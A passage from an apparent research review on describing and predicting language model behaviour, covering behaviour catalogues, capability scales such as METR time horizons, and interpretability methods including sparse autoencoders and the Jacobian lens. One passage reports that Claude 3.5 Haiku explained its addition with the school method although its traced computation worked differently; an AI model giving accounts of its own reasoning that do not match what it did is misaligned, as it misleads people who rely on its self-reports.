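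Musawi and Lu (2025) later tested a similar task in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. GPT-4o decoded every English message in which each letter had been shifted three places in the alphabet, but only 28 per cent of messages made of nonsense words. They think the model had memorised the coded forms of common words. A bias towards probable answers would produce the same gap, so the scores don't support one explanation over the other. They could try DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on only one text. It decoded some nonsense words correctly, but its output included repeated doubts about the answer because it made no sense in English, which looks more like a bias towards probable text.

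Easier tasks may no longer produce enough errors to study. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent of the time with a lot of it. Two Claude models were right every time in both conditions. The experiment didn't compare common and uncommon answers, so it doesn't retest the effect of how common an answer is. But when a model is always right, no rule can improve on predicting a correct answer every time, so researchers would have to use harder tasks or count tokens instead.

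### Catalogues built since

Holtzman and colleagues suggest sorting behaviours by comparing a model's output with its training text. Some regularities appear in both. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would summarise an article if a user added "TL;DR", which people online use to introduce a summary. Others appear only in the output, such as the empty translations that translation systems sometimes return. Still others appear only in the training text, such as the consistency of long human stories, which models had yet to match in 2023.

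Existing catalogues are mostly lists of faults and oddities. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a wiki page, records that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 models often mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The page's founder would like to turn the list into a repeatable test but hasn't had time.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) automated the search with one program that gradually altered prompts to bring out a chosen behaviour and another that generated and tried prompts in bulk. A language model then judged the replies using a list of yes-or-no questions, which the team revised until the model's verdicts matched those of human reviewers. An early version of the questions had led it to count advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. The public collection contains over 175,000 transcripts showing more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models.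 Some patterns appear in 1 per cent of replies to a prompt and others in nearly all of them. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models, so the collection may lack faults that Gemma can't recognise.

In one entry, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers in Russian when asked in English whether to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues say they don't yet have a good explanation. The entry is reproducible, but it isn't much of a rule yet because it doesn't predict which other English questions will get a Russian reply.

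### Metamodels that predict new cases

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gets closer to a metamodel. The researchers used a model's choices to infer a hidden quantity, which they call a latent belief, and predicted other choices from it. In a harder test, they fitted the predictor on two subject areas and tried it on a third, or tried it on questions framed in a new way. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. They were much worse for weaker models, whose choices followed the inferred belief only loosely. This suggests that at least some kinds of behaviour get easier to summarise as models improve.

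How much of a catalogue would apply to a new model seems to depend on the behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers predicted each model's behaviour from measurements of other models. The subjects that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others, and only about 4 per cent of the measurable variation was specific to one model. In tests of what models do when acting as agents, the figure was about 97 per cent. A list of hard subjects could therefore be useful for a model that nobody has tested, but researchers might have to rebuild a list of how agents act almost entirely for each new model.

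### The choice of prompts

An obvious objection to any catalogue is that its contents depend on the prompts chosen. The same rule about repetition loops, applied to the same model, provided 0.53 bits with one set of prompts and 0.025 with another. Weighting every possible string equally wouldn't help, because nearly all of them are gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues accept the dependence and include the distribution of prompts in their definition. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise defines a rare behaviour by the model, the measure and the prompts together.

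A catalogue can be accurate about its own prompts and still mislead about ordinary use. The rates in *WeirdChat* show how often a given prompt leads to a fault, but not how often anyone would write that prompt. OpenAI has instead used AI judges to look for misbehaviour in millions of conversations. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's published rules for its models. These conversations are better evidence about ordinary use, but outsiders can't easily check the results, which could change as people find new uses for the models.

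### The effect of wording

Small changes to a prompt can also change the behaviour. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to encode or decode English messages using a shift cipher with a shift of 6, it got 40 per cent right. When they added an instruction to output only the answer, it got 11 per cent right. A catalogue entry that read "GPT-4o can use a shift cipher" would be close to useless because it leaves out the prompt.

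The formal definition allows for this, because the wording is part of the input x. A rule could need so many exceptions for different wordings that it becomes as long as a list of cases. Here, though, a single clause about whether the prompt lets the model write out intermediate steps might cover much of the difference, since GPT-4o wrote out the letters one by one when decoding with the plain request.

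A model can give different replies to the same prompt. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes sending the prompt many times in fresh sessions, grouping answers that mean the same thing, and treating the distribution of answers across these groups as the behaviour. This accounts for random sampling but not for changes in the prompt's wording.

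### Whether the list ever gets shorter

The most serious worry is that a catalogue could keep growing without producing general rules. Holtzman and colleagues thought it would take decades to catalogue the general principles of the models that already existed in 2023. Some proposed behaviours are also hard to refute. Two researchers claimed that DALL-E 2, an image generator, had a hidden vocabulary of nonsense words with consistent meanings. Showing that one of those words had no fixed meaning would not settle whether others did.

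Copying shows that a catalogued behaviour can lead to something general. But the most successful rule here, that models do better when the answer is probable text, came from thinking about the training task, not from a catalogue. So Holtzman and colleagues are probably too strict in recommending that researchers describe what models do before explaining why they do it.

Researchers could easily test whether the Russian replies follow a general rule. They could vary the topic, layout and phrasing of the lifeboat question until they could state which English prompts get a Russian answer, and then try that rule on new prompts. If no rule did better than a list of the prompts that had worked, the catalogue entry would remain an isolated observation.

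## Can abilities be measured on scales that predict success on new tasks?

People who choose a language model usually want to know whether it will manage tasks that nobody has tried it on. This is a question about its capabilities, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions, but most of the evidence they have is benchmark scores. Several groups of researchers have tried to build scales that would let people infer success on one task from success on another, just as we can infer that someone who lifts 80 kilograms can almost certainly lift 60.

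### Why a benchmark score is not an ability

DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this score is little help in predicting individual answers, because it implies the same chance of success on the easiest question as on the hardest. A score also depends on the mix of questions. In their data, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62 per cent of about 3,800 questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions would lower its score to below 40 per cent without any change to the model.

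Most questions also test several skills at once. To get a mark for a typical word problem, a model has to understand the text, do the calculation and write the answer in the required format, and a failure at any of these loses the mark. Scores also depend on the test's design. A model that guesses on four-option questions will average 25 per cent, and a question with ten simple sums is harder than a question with one, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. The questions may also have been in the model's training data. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse than reported on programming contest problems that were missing from its training data.

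Psychologists call how well a test measures what it is meant to measure its construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from major conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

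These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. A benchmark can also be valid even if its designers never showed that it was. But some problems are in the tests themselves. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, whose questions use numbers that people can handle without a calculator, so a good score doesn't show that a model can do the same mathematics with larger numbers.

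### Separating ability from difficulty

Exam boards have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. One solution is item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who got what right. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. It is 73 per cent if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88 per cent if it is two units higher, and 27 per cent if it is one unit lower.

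The same formula can put different benchmarks on one scale. Suppose model A scores 88 per cent on an easy benchmark and 27 per cent on a hard one. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, A's ability must be 2 and the hard benchmark's difficulty must be 3. A newer model, B, is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73 per cent, so its ability is 4. The formula then predicts that B would score 98 per cent on the easy benchmark.

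Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, uses this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, so old and new models often have few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how Epoch's researchers put benchmarks on a single scale, which lets them compare models that took different ones. The numbers themselves are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that relies on the index, Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A 10-point gap is therefore half the estimated difference between those two models, and doesn't mean that one model is 10 per cent better at anything.

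Epoch's researchers found that the estimated abilities rose in a straight line over time, although the method uses no dates. This suggests that the index measures something real. But a model that is good at coding and poor at medicine can get about the same score as one with the opposite strengths, so a hospital can't use the score to choose between them.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto described each model by a few abilities rather than one. They used benchmark results for about 100 public models instead of training models of different sizes, and reduced each model's scores to a few numbers representing its abilities. They found that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into these abilities. They could also use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how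 well it would do as an agent, working through a task in several steps.

Methods like these infer the scale from whichever models and benchmarks are in the data. Zhou and colleagues object that the results can change when new models are added, and note that two analyses published a few months apart found different underlying factors. Standard item response theory also can't predict success on a new question until some models have attempted it, because the question's difficulty is unknown before then.

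### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by rating questions in advance. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above, for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A separate rating allows for guessing. For example, a puzzle in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

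GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on the scales. On a sample of the questions, the correlation between its ratings and those agreed on by five people averaged 0.86 across the scales. The ratings alone showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. For example, a collection of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable levels of nearly every other skill.

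The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time, counting only questions whose demand on every other scale was no higher. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. Copying the hardest questions 500 times would not change that figure, because the success rate at each level would stay the same. Models trained to reason at length did better on logic and mathematics, and also on understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the latter.

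To predict individual answers, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model, using only the ratings of each question. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the question's text, and with a program that used a numerical summary of the words. Their measure was AUROC. If one picks at random a question the model got right and another it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to the one it got right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages, weighted towards the better models, were:

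| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From a fine-tuned language model | From a summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings helped most where the questions were least familiar, as a general scale should. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks. However, an AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor still put a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. On new benchmarks, it also did worse for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (0.71) than for GPT-4o (0.83). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, and they expect the scales to need extending as models improve.

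*Scales++* (2025) later used the same kind of ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions. This suggests that others find the ratings useful, but the paper didn't independently repeat the predictions on newer models.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a simpler measure of difficulty: how long a task takes a skilled person. Its researchers collected tasks, mostly in software, that take people from seconds to many hours, and had each model attempt them several times. They then fitted a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

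S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this formula is item response theory with the logarithm of the time humans take used as the measure of difficulty.

A time horizon is a compact description from which one can estimate a model's chance of success on a task it has never attempted, provided that the task resembles METR's and somebody knows how long it takes people. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that METR (2026) has tried to correct. The model may finish much faster than a person or take longer.

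The time estimates are uncertain. METR expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger test nearly saturated.

METR's formula also assumes that multiplying the human time by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold. On all 12 measures, their two versions predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR-style fits did.

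### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a reason why success falls with length. Suppose a task is a series of steps, and failing any of them fails the whole task. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute of work, measured in human time, the chance of getting through t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, and a model's 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. A model with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which would explain why a model that can do a one-day task can't reliably do a two-day one.

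This is an analytical model in the full sense, because one can derive new quantities from its premise. For a success rate of 50 per cent, e^(−λt) = 0.5, so t = 0.693/λ. For 80 per cent, t = 0.223/λ. Dividing one by the other removes the failure rate:

t₈₀/t₅₀ = 0.223/0.693 = 0.322

So every model's 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon should be about one seventieth of its 50 per cent horizon. METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 per cent horizon at 59 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 15 minutes. Ord's formula gives 19 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon, and he thought the difference was within the margin of error.

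### The test on Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes. The constant-rate account therefore predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 0.322 × 289 = 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

But 27 minutes is not a direct observation. METR read both horizons off its fitted curve, and setting S(t) to 0.8 in that formula gives

t₈₀/t₅₀ = 4^(−1/β)

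The ratio therefore depends entirely on the fitted slope, β, and 27/289 corresponds to a β of about 0.58. METR's curve could give a different ratio from Ord's even if Ord were right, but doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β in METR's formula and by at least 2 in Ord's. If a model had a constant failure rate, METR's curve fitted to its results would therefore have a β of at least 1, apart from sampling error, and the 80 per cent horizon would be at least a quarter of the 50 per cent one. For Opus 4.5, that would be at least 72 minutes, far more than 27.

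METR also found a mistake in its fitting method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting the mistake reduced recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut would lower Ord's prediction for Opus 4.5 only to 74 minutes.

Sampling error is a better defence of Ord's account. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon was 4.4 times the estimate, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that the data had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours. METR researchers also found that giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a slope for each model. A shared slope gives every model the same ratio between its two horizons, so at least some of the apparent differences in that ratio are probably noise. The Opus 4.5 result therefore counts against a constant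 rate but isn't strong evidence on its own.

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) looked at all the models together, using a formula that lets the failure rate change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s is a length of time that sets how quickly success falls. If k is 1, this is Ord's constant rate. If k is less than 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so a model that has survived the early steps is less likely to fail at later ones. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, typically 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The predicted ratio of the horizons becomes 0.322^(1/k), which for Opus 4.5 gives:

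| Value of k | Predicted 80% horizon from a 50% horizon of 289 minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 93 minutes |
| 0.9 | 82 minutes |
| 0.6 | 44 minutes |
| 0.37 (people) | 14 minutes |

To match METR's 27 minutes, k would have to be about 0.48, which is between the usual values for models and the value for people. But Hamilton's own estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models. Ord called this puzzling in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, though he accepted Hamilton's main result and gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026.

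Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, with each fitting better for seven of the language models he compared. The two curves nearly agree in the middle of the range but not at the ends. Ord reports that Hamilton's gives a 99 per cent horizon one twentieth as long as METR's. Neither curve therefore gives a trustworthy horizon to anyone who needs a model to be right 99 times in 100.

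Ord may have given up too soon. In a footnote to his 2025 paper, he had pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling failure rate. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 8 hours on the rest. It fails 42 per cent of one-hour tasks and 55 per cent of two-hour tasks. If we treat all the tasks as one process, 42 per cent of attempts fail in the first hour and only 23 per cent of the remaining attempts fail in the second. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it appears to fall because most of the attempts that survive the first hour are at the easier tasks.

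Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. Any METR curve with a β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, as long as the rates differ between tasks. It could also come from rates that rise during each task. Opus 4.5's β of 0.58 is in this range, so its short 80 per cent horizon doesn't rule out a constant rate within each task.

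Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these possibilities. If a model succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks because each attempt has a 50 per cent chance, it will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, it will succeed twice in a row on half of them. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected under METR's curve if attempts were independent. Tasks that take humans the same time therefore differ widely in how hard they are for a model.

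Zhao used such repeats to estimate whether the rate changes within tasks, and found no clear evidence of a fall for any model. For five leading models, including Opus 4.5, the results on METR's original suite favoured a rate that rises for at least part of the task. On the larger suite, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the results were not clear in either direction for any of the ten leading models.

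These findings need more checking. The preprint has a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, and the estimates assume that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. An apparent rise in the failure rate could also mean that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths, which would show directly whether failures become more frequent as the work goes on.

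Mixed difficulty also makes "80 per cent horizon" ambiguous. It can mean the length at which a model solves a typical task 80 per cent of the time, or the length at which its average success over all tasks is 80 per cent. According to Zhao, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found that the choice changes the figure by about a factor of ten. That is a larger difference than the one between 93 and 27 minutes in the test of Ord's account.

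### Explaining success or summarising it

The Epoch index and METR's horizons each condense many results into one number per model. That number helps to predict other results of the same kind, but neither measure shows what makes a task hard. The time a task takes humans is at best a proxy for its difficulty. METR found only a weak relation between human time and model success when it tried the method on video tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar finding for a broad range of economically relevant work. Nobody can yet say in advance which kinds of task are ones where human time will predict success well.

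Ord's account tried to explain the failures by proposing a process that produces them. Its simplest form does not fit METR's data well. A version with a different constant failure rate for each task is still consistent with the data, but it is much harder to test because it can fit almost any gentle slope. The account would become useful again if someone could predict a task's failure rate from the task itself.

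Demand ratings come closest to measuring abilities on scales that predict success on new tasks. If a model has an ability of 2 in logic and a question demands 4, Zhou and colleagues would expect the model to fail and would attribute the failure to its logic. This explanation is partly circular, because they infer the ability from earlier failures on questions that demand logic. It still has some content, because the ratings come from the text of a question and helped predict results on benchmarks left out of training. But the program that made those predictions combined 19 ratings in a complicated way, so its success doesn't show that a lack of any particular skill caused a given failure.

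Researchers could check this by rewriting questions to lower the demand for logic without changing the other demands, then testing whether models improve by the predicted amount. Even if they did, the scales would predict only whether an answer is right. A demand profile does not explain why GPT-4 wrote "changed" where the hidden message had "chanted".

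## Can a model's internal parts supply the missing vocabulary?

Engineers can explain a 1970s processor because they know what adders and registers are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to find comparable parts inside language models and explain a model's outputs by naming the parts that produced them. They now have millions of candidate parts, but it is less clear whether knowing the names lets anyone predict what a model will do with a new prompt.

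### How researchers find features and test them

Researchers first run a model on a large amount of text and save its activations at one or more layers. The choice of text affects how useful the resulting features are. When the start-up Goodfire studied Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, it tried several datasets and found that a collection of real chatbot conversations produced the most effective features for chat applications (*Understanding and steering Llama 3*).

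Next they train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the recorded activations. Call the list of activations for one token x. The autoencoder computes a strength f for each item in its dictionary, never below zero, and rebuilds the list from those strengths:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Each d is a direction of length 1, like the arrows for French, legal and question in the earlier example. (Most autoencoders also add a constant.) Training adjusts the directions, and the way of computing the strengths, to make this quantity small on average:

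|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. This term penalizes larger total strength, so the autoencoder does best by describing each activation with only a few items.

For a text that is both French and legal, the network in that example stored the pair (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for French, legal and question rebuild this pair exactly, but so do strengths of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The second term favors the first description, which is correct, because its penalty is 2λ rather than 3.5λ. But suppose the dictionary has room for a fourth item that points at (0.5, 0.87). That item rebuilds the pair alone, with a penalty of only λ. This lower penalty would favor listing "French legal text" as a single feature, although the network stored two.

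The items in the dictionary have no labels, so researchers look at the passages on which each item is most active and guess what those passages have in common, or get another language model to do so, as Goodfire did.

They can then trace connections between features. If an earlier feature has a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a later one, it contributes 1 to the later one's activation. Anthropic's version, circuit tracing, uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder, which learns to reproduce what part of a layer does to its input. The researchers replace those parts with transcoders and draw a graph of which features contributed to the answer. The transcoders don't reproduce the parts exactly, so the researchers add correction terms for each prompt, and the graph attributes some of the answer to these unexplained terms. The method also takes the attention patterns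 as given. It can show that a head moved information from "banana" to the end of a question, but not why the head attended to "banana". Kamath and colleagues were trying to fill this gap.

A graph is only a hypothesis until somebody changes a feature and checks that the output changes as expected. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, interviewed in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, compares this to studying a mouse by turning off a part and seeing whether the expected behaviour stops. Researchers can also strengthen a feature. In 2024 Anthropic greatly strengthened one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

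### Three accounts of addition

Addition is a good test for the method because everyone agrees on the right answers and on at least one way of getting them. Three groups have studied how language models add small numbers, and each described something different.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found two parallel paths. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. If the rough estimate of 92 is off by less than 5, the answer must lie between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5, so the model doesn't have to carry a digit.

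The last-digit feature was also active when the model filled in the publication year of a journal volume, which requires the same kind of sum even though the text contains no plus sign.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the traced graph matched this method. The model had plausibly learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, and had separately learned to do them by predicting the answers.

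Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with most of the detailed work on GPT-J. They found that these models represent a number a roughly as a point on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The point's position depends on a itself and on

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

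The angle 2πa/T goes once round the circle each time a grows by T. To add two numbers, a network can add their angles, using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For T = 10, adding one moves the angle by 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, or five steps, so the sum ends in 5. For T = 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles, 129.6 and 212.4, add up to 342 degrees, which corresponds to 95. An error of only 4 degrees would change this result to 94 or 96, but the same error at T = 10 would not change the final digit. It therefore makes sense for a network to use both.

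*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers studied Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each apply a simple rule, rather than a general procedure or a memorised table. For 36 + 59, one neuron might boost all answers between 90 and 100, and another all answers that end in 5. Only 95 fits both rules, so it gets the largest boost and the model gives it as the answer. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a particular rule, accuracy fell mainly on the sums to which that rule applied.

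| Account | Models studied | How 36 + 59 comes to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A rough estimate near 92, plus a last digit of 5 |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | The angles of 36 and 59 add up to the angle of 95 |
| Bag of heuristics | Llama-3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Many narrow rules add support for 95 |

The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The circle with T = 10 carries the same information as the last-digit path, and the circle with T = 100 can supply the rough size. If a neuron is active only when the combined angle on the T = 10 circle is near 180 degrees, then to someone who recorded that neuron alone, it would look like a rule about sums ending in 5. So the helix may describe how the network stores numbers, and the heuristics may be the parts it uses to compute with them.

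This reconciliation is only a possibility, because nobody has shown it from end to end in one model. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears in only one of the studies, and outsiders can't repeat that study on the same model. Two of the groups examined GPT-J, and their accounts still conflict over whether it adds using one procedure or separate rules. With one procedure, it should add every pair of numbers in its range about equally well, apart from noise, whereas with separate rules it should fail in patches where it lacks a rule. Mapping its errors could show which description predicts them better.

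All three accounts also cover only short sums, and none lets a reader derive how often a model will get a ten-digit sum right.

### Where the method falls short

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published, including the addition case, come from that quarter. Even in these examples, a graph shows only part of the computation, and a person could need hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

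The dictionaries themselves are unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 items on the same activations from Llama-3-8B, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30 per cent of the items were shared between runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features the model really uses. The fourth arrow in the French and legal example suggests how this can happen, since more than one dictionary can describe the same activations cheaply. (Autoencoders can also find items with sensible-looking labels in networks whose weights are random, which is one reason to check an explanation against such a network.)

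A dictionary could differ from run to run and still be a good tool. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reported in March 2025 on how well they did practical jobs. A detector of harmful requests built from a few readable features mostly did worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where the team had expected it to do better. The team also got poor results when it used the features to remove knowledge from a model, and it cut back its work on the method. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of Stanford notes on interpretability, makes a similar criticism, citing the AxBench benchmark, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

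The DeepMind team still saw a use for the tool, which had helped find things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person. When researchers already know what they are looking for, they seem to do better by collecting examples of it and training a probe. A dictionary may therefore supply new terms, but researchers still have to find out which are worth keeping.

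### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic described a method that looks for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Because the method starts from words, it needs no labelling.

Suppose one changes the activations for a token slightly at some layer. The activations in the last layer then change too, both for that token and for later ones. A table of these effects, showing how much each number at the end changes for a small change in each number at the start, is called a Jacobian. The Jacobian for a single prompt depends heavily on that prompt, so the researchers averaged over a thousand prompts and over the positions within them:

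J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ at or after t

Here h_t is the list of activations for token t at the chosen layer, and h_final,t′ is the list for token t′ at the last layer. Multiplying h_t by J estimates its usual effect on the last layer. The model's final step then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the researcher a ranked list of words to read.

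For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 topped the list about 71 per cent of the way through Claude Opus 4.5's layers, followed by 42 slightly later and 49 only in the final layers. The three accounts of addition describe how a model might do one sum, whereas the lens shows the order in which a model does several.

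Every word has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions. About 25 directions are meaningfully active at once in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

### What happened when researchers swapped the words

A word on the list might reflect a decision that the model made elsewhere. To check, Gurnee and colleagues measured how far an activation pointed along two words' directions, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone. They report these results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

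| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | Soccer for rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider for ant | 8 | 6 |
| Capital of France | France for China | Paris | Beijing |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

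The France swap also changed the answers about language and continent, so several parts of the network seem to use the same representation. The last row is perhaps the most informative. The model must identify Spanish to continue the passage, and "Spanish" was on the lens's list while it wrote the continuation, but changing the word made no difference.

Swaps often failed. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, like the spider one, they produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a wider test of whether one representation serves many purposes, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Failures were most common when the original word was only weakly present. Swaps of number words did especially badly, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens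 has the wrong directions for them.

The lens picks out directions by their effect on what a model says, so their effect on unspoken steps is better evidence than their effect on the model's output. To test whether the J-space is special in this respect, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate probe for each middle step and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe, but swapping it changed the answer 61 per cent of the time, while swapping the outside part changed it 28 per cent of the time. When they held the relevant J-space directions fixed, swapping the outside part changed the answer only 6 per cent of the time. Most of what the model represents about China or spiders therefore seems to have little direct effect on this kind of reasoning.

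### What survives without the J-space

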